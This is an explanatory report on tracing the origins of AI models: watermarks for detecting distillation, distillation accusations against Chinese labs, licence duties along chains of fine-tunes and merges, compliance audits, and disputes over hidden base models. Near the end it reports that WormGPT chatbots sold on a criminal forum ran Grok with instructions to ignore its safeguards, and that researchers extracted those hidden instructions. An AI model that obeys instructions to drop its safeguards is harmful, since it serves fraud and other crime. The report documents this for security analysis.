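In *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers distilled 1,200 students for each watermark setting, from 24 starting architectures with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. Their test caught 96 to 100% of the students of every teacher they tried, at a threshold that allows about a 5% chance of a false accusation. When they used a stricter threshold and distillation settings that showed students less of the teacher's less likely choices, the test still caught every student if the watermark depended on one earlier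 token, but only about half if it depended on three.

The paper argues that a student can't avoid the mark without also failing to learn the task. This is not settled, because other work that Rawat and colleagues cite found that further training can often weaken or remove watermarks. A watermark also can't help trace answers that the provider gave out before adding it. Finding the mark in a student wouldn't show how the student got the text, either. People post chatbot answers all over the web, and a developer who collected enough of those pages might pick up some of the mark without querying the model.

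### Claude and Kimi

The main evidence for distillation has come from providers' records of who used their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

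According to Anthropic, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, concentrating on coding, computer use and multi-step tasks that use tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says it linked the activity to Moonshot through request metadata (technical details sent with each query), which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For the campaigns in general, it also cites IP addresses, infrastructure features and, in some cases, other companies that saw the same activity. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three developers had responded publicly by publication.

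The evidence is detailed, and staff profiles are more specific than anything the statistical tests can give. But the post doesn't include the records it describes, so outsiders can't check the match. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and uses it in the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, though it also describes a reseller network that made detection harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

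Access logs also don't record what happens to answers after they are sent, so they can show that someone at Moonshot asked Claude millions of questions, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. That many answers would be more than enough for distillation, since DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on 800,000 examples. Anthropic's evidence comes closest to linking queries to a product in the case of MiniMax. Anthropic says it caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched the company's public plans.

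The argument became a diplomatic dispute in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

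Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that the next day researchers called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that the officials had given no evidence, and also that training on a model's output is not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in the output. The second objection could be right even if Moonshot did everything the officials allege.

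Shen quotes a reply from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 owes its abilities to Fable's answers, but a weaker one against a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. Anthropic claimed in February that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The 3.4 million exchanges took place months before Fable was available, so Xian's dates have no bearing on them, and they can't support the officials' claim about Fable. At most they show that Moonshot had used Claude this way before.

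This would be hard to settle with the statistical tests. Rawat and colleagues' method would need an earlier Kimi model as its reference, ideally one not trained on Claude's outputs. If Anthropic's February account is true, recent Kimi models may already have been, and the comparison would understate any further effect. The test would also need Claude's full reasoning and a margin set using models distilled from Claude, which an investigator would have to train first.

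Disclosure by the developer is simpler and more reliable than inferring ancestry from outputs. The seven public students of R1 were useful test cases only because their developers had named the teacher, although the hub has no field for that information. A developer that denies distillation could let an independent auditor search its training data for the exchanges in the provider's logs. Both companies would have to give the auditor records they have so far kept private.

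## What must people who share a modified model pass on under its licence?

A parent model's licence often requires people to name the parent, although Hugging Face does not. A licence is permission from whoever holds the rights in a work, usually with conditions. Without one, copyright law by default stops anyone else from copying or sharing the work. F consists mostly of company A's weights, so the hobbyist who publishes F needs A's permission and must meet A's conditions. The people who publish M and Q need A's permission too, because their models contain the same weights.

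Chen and colleagues found that 28% of the 378 popular text models they sampled had no licence. Strictly speaking, only the owners of those models may share modified copies. All of this assumes that copyright covers model weights, which is unsettled and matters once someone breaks the terms.

### What the main licences require

| Licence | What must go with a modified model | Limits on use | Models trained on its outputs |
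|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | None | Not mentioned |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices, a note in changed files | None | Not mentioned |
| Llama 4 | Copy of the agreement, a "Notice" file, "Built with Llama", a name starting with "Llama" | Meta's use policy | Name must start with "Llama" |
| Open RAIL-M | Copy of the licence, existing notices, a note in changed files, the use limits | 13 banned uses | Covered as derivatives |
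| Kimi K3 | Copyright notice and licence text | Lawful use only, with extra terms for large businesses | Not mentioned |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the original licence text and notices. The hobbyist can release F under a different licence as long as those stay with it.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has broader conditions. Anyone who shares a derivative must include the agreement and an attribution file, display "Built with Llama" on a related page, and follow Meta's list of banned uses. A company with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the model.

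Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. A hobbyist in Paris therefore has no permission to fine-tune one, though people there may use a finished product that contains one.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, are designed to pass limits on use from one user to the next. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration that trained a large open language model, wrote one called Open RAIL-M, which sets 13 such limits. Anyone who shares a derivative must include these limits in their own licence as an "enforceable provision" and require their users to obey them. Derivatives include student models trained on text that the original generated, so the limits formally apply to distilled models too.

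The lawyer Mitchell (2023) points out in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that this clause requires people to make the limits enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it leaves open who could enforce them. BigCode, the project behind the code model StarCoder, loosened the wording in its own version to accept similar limits that serve the same purpose. That version also requires people who share a modified model to document their changes at least as well as the original model was documented. Most hub users would find this hard to meet, since Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

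### Terms change between versions

Moonshot AI used two different licences for its Kimi models within about a year. Its *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2 adds one paragraph to the ordinary MIT text. That paragraph requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently, even if the product uses only a derivative of the model. This clause applies to companies such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which has used a Kimi model.

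In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked what "is used for" covers. If someone uses Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trains a separate model on it, does a product built on that model need the label? Duan also found it unclear what qualifies as a derivative work and how to count monthly users when people can sublicense the model.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that Moonshot changed the licence again when it released K3's weights in July. The text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps the display rule and adds one for companies that sell access to the model, for example through an API. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, from any source, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially. A company with the same revenue that only builds K3 into a feature of its own product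 does not need one. The licence still does not define "derivative works", so Duan's question remains open.

Meta has changed its terms too. The Llama 3 licence banned using the model's outputs to improve a different language model. Llama 3.1 allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama", as Mitchell's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows. Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, with none of these conditions, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

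That release runs against the recent trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with unrestricted open licences account for a shrinking share of downloads, and that licences with acceptable-use policies have mostly taken their place. A lineage record therefore needs to identify the exact version of a parent model, because "made from Llama" or "made from Kimi" is not enough to work out which licence terms a modifier must follow.

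### One licence along the example chain

Suppose company A is Meta, and I is a Llama 4 model. The terms would then apply as follows:

- **F:** The hobbyist accepts the agreement by downloading I. To publish F, the hobbyist adds the agreement and the "Notice" file, displays "Built with Llama", and calls the model something like Llama-Medical. The hobbyist owns the changes but not the weights underneath.
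- **G:** The other hobbyist does the same for the Japanese model.
- **M:** The person merging F and G may never have visited Meta's website. Under the agreement, anyone who uses or distributes any portion of the model accepts its terms, so the same duties apply.
- **Q:** Shrinking the model removes none of the duties.
- **The firm:** It displays "Built with Llama" in its product or documentation and follows the use policy.

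If F were an adapter, the hobbyist's file would contain none of Meta's weights, so it would be arguable whether the agreement has to go with the file. The naming rule would still apply, because it covers any model trained or fine-tuned using Llama.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was built from Llama-3.1-8B, but its name begins with "DeepSeek". Read literally, the Llama 3.1 licence requires the name to begin with "Llama", so this name breaks the licence unless Meta agreed to an exception.

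The outcome would be different if company A had released I under Open RAIL-M, which bans 13 uses, including providing medical advice or interpreting medical results. The hobbyist could perhaps fine-tune I on medical questions for research, but a firm that put Q in front of patients would break the terms. The firm would find this out only if the people who made F, M and Q had all repeated the limits. If M's maker labelled the model "MIT" and left them out, A's terms would still apply, but Q would look safe to build on from its page.

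### When the parents have different licences

Merging by averaging works best between models with a common ancestor, so conflicts in a merge often come from terms the modifiers added, and not from the base developer. Suppose I has the Apache 2.0 licence and the two hobbyists chose their own licences for F and G:

| F's licence | G's licence | What M's maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | MIT | Choose almost any licence and keep all the notices |
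| Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 (no commercial use) | Release M for non-commercial use and keep all the notices |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 (same terms for derivatives) | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Nothing, without separate permission from one of the hobbyists |

In the last row, no licence for M can satisfy both F's licence, which requires M to carry terms that allow commercial use, and G's, which forbids commercial use.

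Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, built a tool that automates this check. For each upstream licence, it lists the licences that a derived work may carry, then keeps only those that appear on every list:

allowed(M) = allowed(F) ∩ allowed(G)

If no licence satisfies every parent model's terms, the only solutions are to drop a parent or get new permission. Adding parents to a merge can only narrow the choice of licences, so anyone sharing the model with 65 listed parents needs to check all 65 parents' licences, plus the licences of those parents' ancestors.

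The researchers also tried the tool on existing licence conflicts further along the chain. Choosing a different licence would have resolved 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and the models trained on them, and 86.4% of those between models and the applications that use them.

### How often people keep the terms

Most people who modify a model keep its licence label. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face and found different labels in 14.98%. A change is not necessarily a breach, since a modifier may add new terms to an MIT model. But the changes mostly move away from compliance. Models under Google's Gemma terms, which require people to pass on a copy of the agreement and its use limits, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT models. The low overall rate also makes compliance look better than it is, because more than 60% of the licences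 reported on the hub are permissive, and modifiers have little reason to drop them.

A label is only part of what the licences ask for. In the permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application on GitHub that uses the model. They then took the chains in which all three items had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, and searched the files for the licence text and a copyright notice:

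| Item | Number checked | Has the licence text | Has a copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence they claimed to have. Large organisations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on the hub, only seven had both items. The search could have missed text in unusual places, but a check against full scans suggested it found about 94% of the relevant files.

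The hub's design seems to be the cause. GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users usually pick a licence in the model card's metadata without adding a file. If company A never included a copyright notice with model I, the hobbyist has no notice to keep. The practical risk is probably small when the owner chose the label, since a company that advertised its model as Apache 2.0 would have trouble suing someone for relying on that label. The risk is greater when someone further down the chain chose it.

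Even when a model's paperwork is complete, applications that use the model rarely include its copyright notice. The audit found 2,104 links between such a model and an application, and only 121 of the applications (5.75%) contained the notice.

The licence-drift study, which used a larger sample of GitHub projects, reported that 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications broke the model's licence. But 84.9% of these conflicts involved a model under a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, and an application under a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues also ran the same links through a European Commission tool that does not cover machine-learning licences, and it flagged only 3.2%.

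Whether the pattern is a breach depends on what the application contains. The researchers found applications by searching Python code for model names. Code that downloads a Llama model by name includes none of its weights, and the person who runs it gets the model, with its licence, from the hub. An MIT label on such code may be proper. The same objection applies to the 5.75% figure. These studies show that licence terms are no longer visible by the time a model reaches an application, but not that a third of applications are breaking the law.

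*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem under the name "licence laundering". Of the 232,270 chains it traces, 62.3% include at least one item with no declared licence. A few famous datasets account for much of this. ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection, declares no licence, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it declare one.

In the chains where every item had a recognised licence, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Each type of licence with stronger duties lasted less than 7% of the time. Machine-learning licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder had dropped its RAIL terms. The drift study found that only 0.4% were kept at this step, probably because its sample included many more small projects and models with undeclared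 training data.

None of the three studies measured what happens between a base model and its fine-tunes, merges or quantised copies, which is the step that matters most for F, G, M and Q. The figures from Laufer and colleagues are the closest evidence, but they cover only labels. The laundering and permissive-washing studies were also limited to models that declare their training data, which make up about 7% of the hub and may be better or worse documented than the rest.

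### Who can enforce a licence

The rights holder can enforce a licence, but a person harmed by the model usually cannot. If Q recommends a dangerous dose, the patient has no agreement with company A or anyone else in the chain, and would have to rely on general liability law. Company A could sue the firm for breaking a ban on medical advice, but it has little to gain from doing so. The hobbyists have, at most, rights in their own changes, and they probably can't afford lawyers.

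Company A's strongest claim would be copyright infringement, and its chances would depend on which term somebody broke. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are promises. Someone who ignores a condition is copying without permission, but breaking a covenant leads only to a contract claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about open-source software, a US appeals court treated the licence's terms as conditions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) says that only limits tied directly to the rights that copyright grants can be conditions. A duty to keep a notice when copying probably qualifies, but a ban on medical advice may not, because it concerns what people do with the answers.

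Both kinds of term depend on copyright, which Henderson and Lemley think weights probably lack. US copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley argue that choosing training data and methods is similar. They add that weights are functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Developers could reply that they deliberately shape a model's behaviour, for example by choosing data that gives it a particular political outlook. They could also point to passages of training text that a model has memorised, but they seldom own that text and tend to deny in court that memorisation is common.

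Without copyright, company A could rely only on a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. The hobbyist agreed by clicking "I Accept". The firm downloaded Q from a stranger's page and may not have agreed, whatever the agreement says about people who merely use the model. If the agreement had been included with F, M and Q, company A could at least argue that the firm knew the terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy.

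The naming rule for models trained on outputs is even weaker, because people post Llama's answers on the web, where a developer can collect them without accepting Meta's licence.

Courts have enforced licences on ordinary software, where copyright in the code is not in doubt. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to stay open. For AI models, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its use limits by December 2024, despite many public violations. They found it telling that no developer had sued any of the many people making fake intimate images with image generators, whose terms ban uses that defame or harass people. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites offering such images, but as a public authority, not a licensor.

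### What use limits can still do

A licence's use restrictions do not stop a downloaded model from running. Open RAIL-M reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely, but a copy on a laptop can run without connecting to the licensor. The terms are unlikely to deter someone planning fraud, and if anyone removes the licence text before sharing the model, it looks unrestricted to the next recipient. A closed model's provider can suspend a customer's account, which is the only kind of enforcement Henderson and Lemley found developers using.

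The best argument for limits on use is that they give a developer grounds to ask for a takedown. If somebody publishes a version of model I for a banned purpose, company A can end that person's licence and ask the hub to remove the page. The hub can agree without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright covers model weights. Removing the page makes the model harder to find and stops ordinary users from downloading it there.

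Copyright takedown requests have worked badly once a model has spread. In March 2023, Meta sent them to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. Takedown requests also have no effect on sites that ignore them.

Use limits probably have the most effect on companies that check licences before building a product, and these companies can obey only the limits they can see. In the laundering study, Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders not to rely on labels and to add contracts or gated access, which makes people accept the terms before downloading. If company A gated I, it would have a record of who agreed to what. People who download F would not have to accept the terms unless the hobbyist gated F as well.

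Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban. They acknowledge that weak licences leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they also see harm in strong ones, because companies use them to discourage safety research and keep out competitors as well as to forbid abuse. A legal ban would apply to a firm whether or not anyone upstream had kept the licence file.

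## What happened when a model's origin was hidden or a derivative was misused?

Licences and hub records depend on modifiers being honest about where their models came from. Some developers have not disclosed this, and one faced an accusation for which the accuser later apologised. Only the cases that somebody discovered are known, and most involve famous models, public weights or careless concealment, so they can't show how often people successfully hide a model's origin.

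### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights and is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many parallel sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Four days later, the group HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub, alleging that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B by copying its weights into a larger mixture and continuing the training.

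The evidence was a similarity in how widely the weights were spread in each layer's attention tables. The correlation between the two models averaged 0.927 and ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 across four types of table, while most pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly made by upcycling, and its spread stayed close to its parent's across the layers.

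This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the paper's tone implies. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.9. Some models within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9 with one another, which the paper attributes to shared infrastructure and methods. If that is right, similar training alone can produce a score close to Pangu's. A correlation also can't support the paper's claims that Huawei fabricated its technical report and that the main contributors probably knew.

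The accusers' second piece of evidence was a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team that remained in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). But the notice shows only where the code came from, since developers routinely run their own weights on other people's open-source code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. The accusers' analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived.

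Pangu's origin is still an open question. *modelDNA* states that no neutral party could rerun the numbers, but Huawei had published the weights, so the obstacle was more the effort required than access to the model. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared 25 models and listed Pangu under "models of unclear origin".

Zhang and Goldstein also ran an experiment relevant to one of HonestAGI's guesses, that Huawei changed the tokenizer and reinitialized some of the token embeddings. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer, reset its embeddings to zero and trained it on 12 billion tokens. Their test, which compares the embeddings of tokens that two models share, found no significant link to the original after 1.6 billion tokens but a very strong one after 3.3 billion, because the layers that weren't reset had caused the new embeddings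 to return to the old arrangement. Changing the tokenizer therefore doesn't by itself hide a model's origin. However, Pangu's reported training run of 13 trillion tokens was about a thousand times longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the link would survive that much training.

Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could have legally built on it as long as it kept the notices. The dispute is about whether Huawei's model was "trained from scratch." Copies of the weights saved during the first days of training would have been much better evidence than a signed statement, which would only have repeated Huawei's denial. A model that started from random weights would not resemble Qwen at that stage. The copies would have been especially strong evidence if Huawei had published their hashes at the time.

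### Two cases that public weights settled

The makers of Llama3-V presented it in 2024 as their own extension of Meta's Llama 3 to images. That June, a user alleged on the GitHub page of MiniCPM, a Chinese family of models, that Llama3-V used work taken from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. One test used oracle bone inscriptions, the oldest known Chinese writing. Zhang and Goldstein write that the testers used rare inscriptions as questions and the matching modern characters as answers. Unrelated models are unlikely to share knowledge this obscure.

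Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised within days and withdrew the model. Tracing worked because it led to people who controlled the upload and cared about their reputations.

A card naming Llama 3 as the base of Llama3-V would have been partly true, but it could have misled people by leaving out the intermediate model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which was built on Llama 3. A weight comparison with Llama 3 would have supported the incomplete card. Only someone who thought to compare the model with MiniCPM would have noticed the omission.

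Had the authors published hashes, an exact copy would have been obvious, but a little random noise is enough to change a hash. Zhang and Goldstein measured what such a disguise costs by adding noise to the token embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Noise, relative to the typical size of the weights | Cosine similarity to the original | Score on a general knowledge test (guessing gets 25%) |
|---|---|---|
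| None | 1 | 54.1% |
| 10% | 0.995 | 53.7% |
| 30% | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 100% | 0.707 | 26.0% |

Adding light noise to a model's weights stops its hash from matching and barely harms the model. Noise heavy enough to interfere with a weight comparison ruins the model, and Zhang and Goldstein's test still matched the original and noised versions at the highest noise level in the table.

The maker of Reflection-70B apparently named the wrong parent model. Reflection-70B was released in September 2024 and marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune of Llama 3.1. *modelDNA* reports that its claims were discredited when people on the internet compared its weights with those of other models. The comparison pointed to the older Llama 3 as the parent. Meta had no need to act, because both licences allow fine-tuning. If the release had included a hash of the exact parent, anyone could have found the mismatch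 in minutes. The version also mattered legally, since Llama 3's terms on using outputs to train other models were stricter than those of Llama 3.1.

### South Korea's contest for home-grown models

In January 2026, the origin of competitors' models determined who could stay in a South Korean government contest. The science ministry was running the contest to develop "sovereign" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that do not depend on foreign ones. Five teams entered the first round. Development from scratch was a criterion, and the ministry had said that fine-tuning an overseas model did not count, Digital Today reported.

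On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged on GitHub that Solar Open 100B, the entry from the company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by China's Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling factors, one for each number that passes between layers.

LayerNorm similarity is poor evidence of descent, at least when measured by plain cosine. Unrelated tables of ordinary weights have a cosine near zero, but scaling factors usually start at 1 and stay positive, which makes any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If both lists have average m and standard deviation s, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about:

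m² / (m² + s²)

If s is a quarter of m, this comes to 0.94. An investigator who knew only that related models score near 1 would mistake that score for a match. Comparing it with the scores of several unrelated models would expose the error.

Upstage responded by holding a public verification meeting in Seoul, and Ko posted an apology. The ministry still put Solar Open through an extra round of checks. As in the Huawei case, borrowed code had added to the suspicion. Upstage said it had used open-source code under the Apache licence to make its model easier to run, and corrected the wording that credited the source.

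On 8 January, AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported that Naver Cloud's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that the language model can work with. The ministry announced the results a week later and dropped Naver, citing the encoder's weights as the reason, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that the ministry also dropped NC AI, a subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. LG, Upstage and SK Telecom advanced, although SK Telecom had faced criticism over its own model.

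*LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round of South Korea sovereign* (Yoo, 2026) describes Naver's exclusion as last-minute, and the ministry then had to plan a separate search for a fourth team. A complete parts list at entry could have raised the question of foreign parts much sooner. The list would have had to name individual components, because "fine-tuned from a foreign model" does not clearly describe a system with one foreign part. None of Hugging Face's four labels describes such a system either.

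Unlike anyone in the Huawei dispute, the ministry had also written a rule, and it could demand evidence from entrants and remove a team that broke the rule. Upstage had a strong reason to open its records quickly, because it would have lost its place if it had failed the check.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is a coding model from the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool. People can use the model but can't download it, so nobody outside can compare its weights with anything. Its base came out over several days:

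| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Cursor launches Composer 2 with prices and test scores, but names no base model |
| Within hours | A developer finds "kimi-k2p5" in the model's identifier, and a Cursor employee confirms the base |
| 20 March | Moonshot AI says that Cursor's use is authorised |
| By 21 March | A Cursor co-founder admits that leaving out the base was a mistake |
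| Later in March | Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 and describes the further training |
| May | Cursor launches Composer 2.5 and names the same base on its product page |

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out that the launch materials presented Composer 2 as a new model from Cursor. Co-founder Aman Sanger also told Bloomberg that the model was trained only on code. That could be true only of Cursor's own share of the training, because the base model, Kimi K2.5, is a general model that handles text, images and video.

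VentureBeat credits the discovery to a developer, Fynn, who routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local computer and read the identifier in an outgoing request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead says that the base became known after Kimi employees examined the model. Both may have happened, but VentureBeat's account includes the identifier. Fynn noted that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception. If Cursor had kept the block and stayed silent, outsiders would have had only the model's answers as evidence, and those are much harder to interpret.

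Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of objecting to the omission. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may still have failed to give the attribution that Kimi's public licence requires of large products. But a separate agreement can replace those terms, so the missing attribution may not have been a breach.

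The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later disclosed a long stage of further pretraining, mostly on code. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reinforcement learning followed in sessions that imitated real use of the product. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the model went into the Kimi base. That figure can't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi.

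Cursor's customers needed to know on launch day that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A firm that bars Chinese models could then have decided whether to use Composer 2 before sending it any code. If somebody later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a firm with no such rule would still need to know that Composer 2 was built on it. One accurate line naming the base model in a model card or bill of materials would have been enough for both firms.

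### Harvey's Tenet and disclosure from the start

Harvey, a legal software company, faced the same choice later in 2026 and named the base of its Tenet model in the launch announcement. Harvey describes Tenet as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with further training for long legal tasks. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) writes that Harvey spent about two months training the model in roughly 1,750 simulated legal work environments. The finished model fully completed almost twice as many general legal tasks as K3.

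Tenet's origin was already known, so people could go straight to debating whether the base was a good choice. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* noted that a company backed by OpenAI had used Chinese weights in a model for privileged client work. Because law firms know this, they can weigh it for themselves.

Wu lists other companies that have built coding products on Kimi, including Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain. Wu also describes how the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the first round of fine-tuning for its open model Inkling, and the company's documentation mentions this. Inkling did not start from Chinese weights. In the terms used here, the models that supplied the answers are its teachers, not its parents.

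Harvey's disclosure lets a client trace the model back only as far as K3. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned of such models that "We might not know what's in there" (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its training data or history. Tests on the weights can reveal a little more. For example, Zhang and Goldstein found no significant link between the earlier Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, so K2 does not appear to be a copy of its best-known Chinese rival. But these tests can't show what Moonshot trained K2 on.

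### Misuse that somebody could stop

People who misuse derivative models often have good reason to hide the base model, since a seller can charge more for a "custom" criminal chatbot than for someone else's model with new instructions. As with the origin disputes, the cases below are only those that investigators noticed or the makers revealed, so competent criminals are probably under-represented.

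In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported on two chatbots offered for sale on a criminal forum under the name WormGPT. Its researchers got the chatbots to output their hidden instructions. One was xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

The Grok-based service had to send every request to xAI's servers, so xAI could look for the account and close it. xAI did not need a reliable record of the model's origin, because it already had the logs and only needed to know that it should search them. The seller could open another account, but xAI would then have another chance to catch the service. Mistral has no such control over a copy of Mixtral on somebody else's machine.

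In July 2023, the security company SlashNext reported that the original WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. This did not help stop the service, because EleutherAI could not recall the weights. WormGPT closed the following month, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator without relying on the model's ancestry.

Hubs can act against misused derivatives when the base model's developer can't. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, mostly from the hub Civitai, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were LoRA adapters for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Their pages usually listed the base model, since an adapter is useless without it, so their origin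 was seldom in doubt.

Civitai had banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that depict them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned those models too. The ban covered thousands of files, regardless of who had made them, but it could not remove copies that users had already saved. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without the subject's consent.

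If hubs shared the hashes of models they had removed, each could automatically block exact re-uploads. To catch altered copies, a hub would also need to compare weights, which is feasible for adapters because the files are small. But an adapter's weights don't reveal whom it depicts, so somebody still has to run it or recognise the name.

### Misuse that nobody upstream could stop

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, studied one dark-web forum for a month in autumn 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. The charity's analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The charity found that offenders relied on openly available image generators and shared versions fine-tuned on pictures of known victims.

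Investigators knew which family of base models was involved, but neither the developer nor a public hub could remove the derivatives, because offenders ran them on their own computers and shared them privately. A lineage record would have done little about those images. It would have been more useful in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset and nobody could list the models descended from it.

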